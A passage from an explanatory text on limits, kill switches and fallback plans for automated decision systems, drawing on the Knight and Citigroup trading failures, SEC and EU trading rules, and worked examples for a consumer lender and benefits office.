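Limits on single actions come first because they prevent harm without anyone noticing a fault. But they miss errors made up of many normal-looking actions. Suppose a software loop issues every loan at the lender 20 times. Each €400 loan passes the €2,000 limit, but the lender pays out about €970,000 a minute instead of €49,000. The cap on the total stops the payouts after about a minute. Without it, a 40-minute fault would pay out nearly €39 million.

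The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends a similar check. When software splits a large order into small ones, the firm should compare the running total of the small orders with the original order. Knight's router would have failed this check almost immediately.

ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which a trader may override. It recommends making the override take some effort, such as entering the order again. But Citigroup's trader might have retyped 58 million in the wrong field. Requiring the trader to type the basket's total value would have been a better test, because a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares would not expect to type $196 billion.

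A limit also needs a rule for missing data. Citigroup's soft block could not calculate the basket's value, yet it let the trader continue. For large trades, software should treat a check it can't complete as a failed one. If the lender applied that rule, it would refuse every applicant whenever the credit bureau was offline. It could instead approve small purchases on the remaining data and ask other shoppers to wait.

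The kill switch comes late in the order because it can't reverse what has already happened. When Knight stopped its router, it still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and owed others that it did not have. A fallback plan has to cover the effects of decisions already made as well as new cases.

### What trading rules require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to US exchanges. In the Knight case, the SEC said the rule requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

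About five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Because of a drafting mistake, it did not state that the controls themselves complied. Correct wording would still not have revealed the gap, because the reviews behind the certificate had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The EU's rules, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to:

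- test algorithms away from the live system, have a designated person authorise their release, and set limits on what they may trade;
- block orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated person restarts it;
- have both the trader and independent risk staff monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event;
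- be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, and know which algorithm and trader or client each order came from;
- assess their systems and controls every year, and check that they can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

Senior management must approve the report from the annual assessment, and the firm must fix any deficiencies it identifies. These duties are much more specific than the AI Act's requirement for a stop button "or similar procedure". But a rule on alerts can't ensure that anyone responds. Citigroup's 284 alerts about large orders all appeared within six seconds of the start of selling.

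ESMA published its non-binding briefing on 26 February 2026 to explain how to apply RTS 6, without changing the text of RTS 6 itself. The briefing followed a review prompted by the 2022 crash. The review found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust".

ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that no one has tested. It also expects a firm to be able to suspend a vendor's algorithm without the vendor's consent. The checkout lender should want the same power over a model it buys. Otherwise, an outage at the vendor could leave the lender unable to stop its own lending.

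ESMA has proposed a separate new standard, RTS 7a, for trading venues' circuit breakers. The European Commission cites ESMA's final report on the standard in a legal act of February 2026.

### Does this work outside trading?

In trading, a fault can show up within minutes as a strange price, a large position or a loss. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 loan applicants, each sees only their own refusal and has no reason to suspect a fault. The lender saves money at first because it makes fewer loans. Someone whose benefits stop by mistake may not find out until the next payment fails to arrive.

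Firms outside trading therefore have to create their own warning signals. The lender normally refuses about 63 of every 500 applicants. Suppose its software halts the model whenever it has refused more than 150 of the last 500. If a corrupted data feed makes the model refuse everyone, the software halts it after about 100 applications, or 43 seconds. Chance alone would almost never push refusals past that limit.

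The same control would miss a fault that affected only a small group. If the model refused every member of a group that made up 1% of applicants, the overall refusal rate would rise from 12.5% to about 13.4%. That rise would be too small to trigger the halt, and the lender would wrongly refuse about 1,750 people a day. To find such a fault, the lender would need complaints or the slower comparisons between groups described earlier.

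Trades are also easier to undo than many other decisions. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at absurd prices, including trades in Accenture at one cent. The lender can invite everyone it refused during a fault to apply again, provided its log identifies them. But as with false default reports, it can't undo what others decided in the meantime.

Halting a system can do more harm than the fault. Suppose a fault causes a lender's model to wrongly refuse an extra 5% of applicants, or about seven people a minute. A complete halt would spare those seven a wrongful refusal but turn away about 115 others whom the model would still have approved. The lender should keep approving loans and hold only the refusals until someone has found the fault. If the model were wrongly approving people, the lender should hold the approvals and keep issuing refusals.

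A benefits office could similarly stop its software from cutting payments or demanding repayment, and keep paying each person the last amount that staff had confirmed. Some people would receive too much for a few weeks, but nobody would lose their rent money because of a software fault. In content moderation, a platform could let people post but limit how widely unchecked posts spread. Switching off the program that removes posts could leave threats and abuse online, while blocking all new posts would silence everyone.

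As with held payments, someone has to choose beforehand which kind of mistake to favour. There is good evidence from trading that automatic limits can stop large losses, but that evidence can't show how many overpayments to accept to avoid leaving one family without money for rent.

### When the controls stop the wrong thing

Citigroup's software suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. The change was probably sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the mistaken order, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%, and Citigroup restored that limit four days later. If the 15% limit had been given an expiry date, someone would have had to justify keeping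 it.

False halts can also outnumber real ones. Suppose the lender's software decides every minute whether to halt, and each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a false halt. That produces about 53 false halts a year. If each lasts ten minutes, they interrupt about 73,000 applications. If the lender also has two real faults a year, and each would expose 5,600 people without the control, the control disrupts more than six times as many applications as it protects.

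A stricter test would reduce the false halts but might take longer to detect a real fault. The lender could also respond in steps. A strong warning would stop lending, while a weak one might only trigger the €200 loan cap, which costs less than a halt if the alarm is false.

Blocking one action can make a related one dangerous. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a sale of the same size at the same price. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its size limit. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase first, split it and sent orders for 2 million shares back to the market. They saw the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The limit had worked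 correctly on each order, but the staff received no notice that the two were linked.

### Switches that work, and people who may use them

A firm can't know that its kill switch works without testing it. RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their shutdown arrangements every year. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems separately and never following an order through all of them.

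The lender could run a drill at a quiet hour and measure the time from pressing the button to the last decision. It might find that the model stops but a queue of finished decisions still goes out, or that shops' systems resend every unanswered application at once when lending resumes. If applications arrived at the average rate during a ten-minute halt, about 1,400 would be resent within a few seconds.

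The fallback needs the same testing. Knight's staff made the problem worse by returning to an earlier version that still contained Power Peg. A lender that plans to fall back on last year's model should regularly run recent applications through it. Otherwise, the lender may discover during an emergency that the old model can't read the credit bureau's new file format.

Someone also needs clear authority to shut the system down. Knight's technical staff tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders, and they had no guidance on when to disconnect it. The European Commission requires a trading firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill switch or to be able at all times to reach the people who control it.

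At the lender, the duty officer should be able to halt the model without asking permission, because every ten minutes spent looking for a manager exposes another 1,400 applicants to a possible fault. Managers also need to accept some unnecessary halts. If an officer loses a bonus for halting the model over a data error that proves harmless, the next officer will probably wait for more evidence.

Restarting the model or loosening a limit can wait for a second person's approval. A limit that traders can raise at will is little better than a pop-up they can click through. The PRA found that Citigroup traders changed one system's maximum order value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's own policy required.
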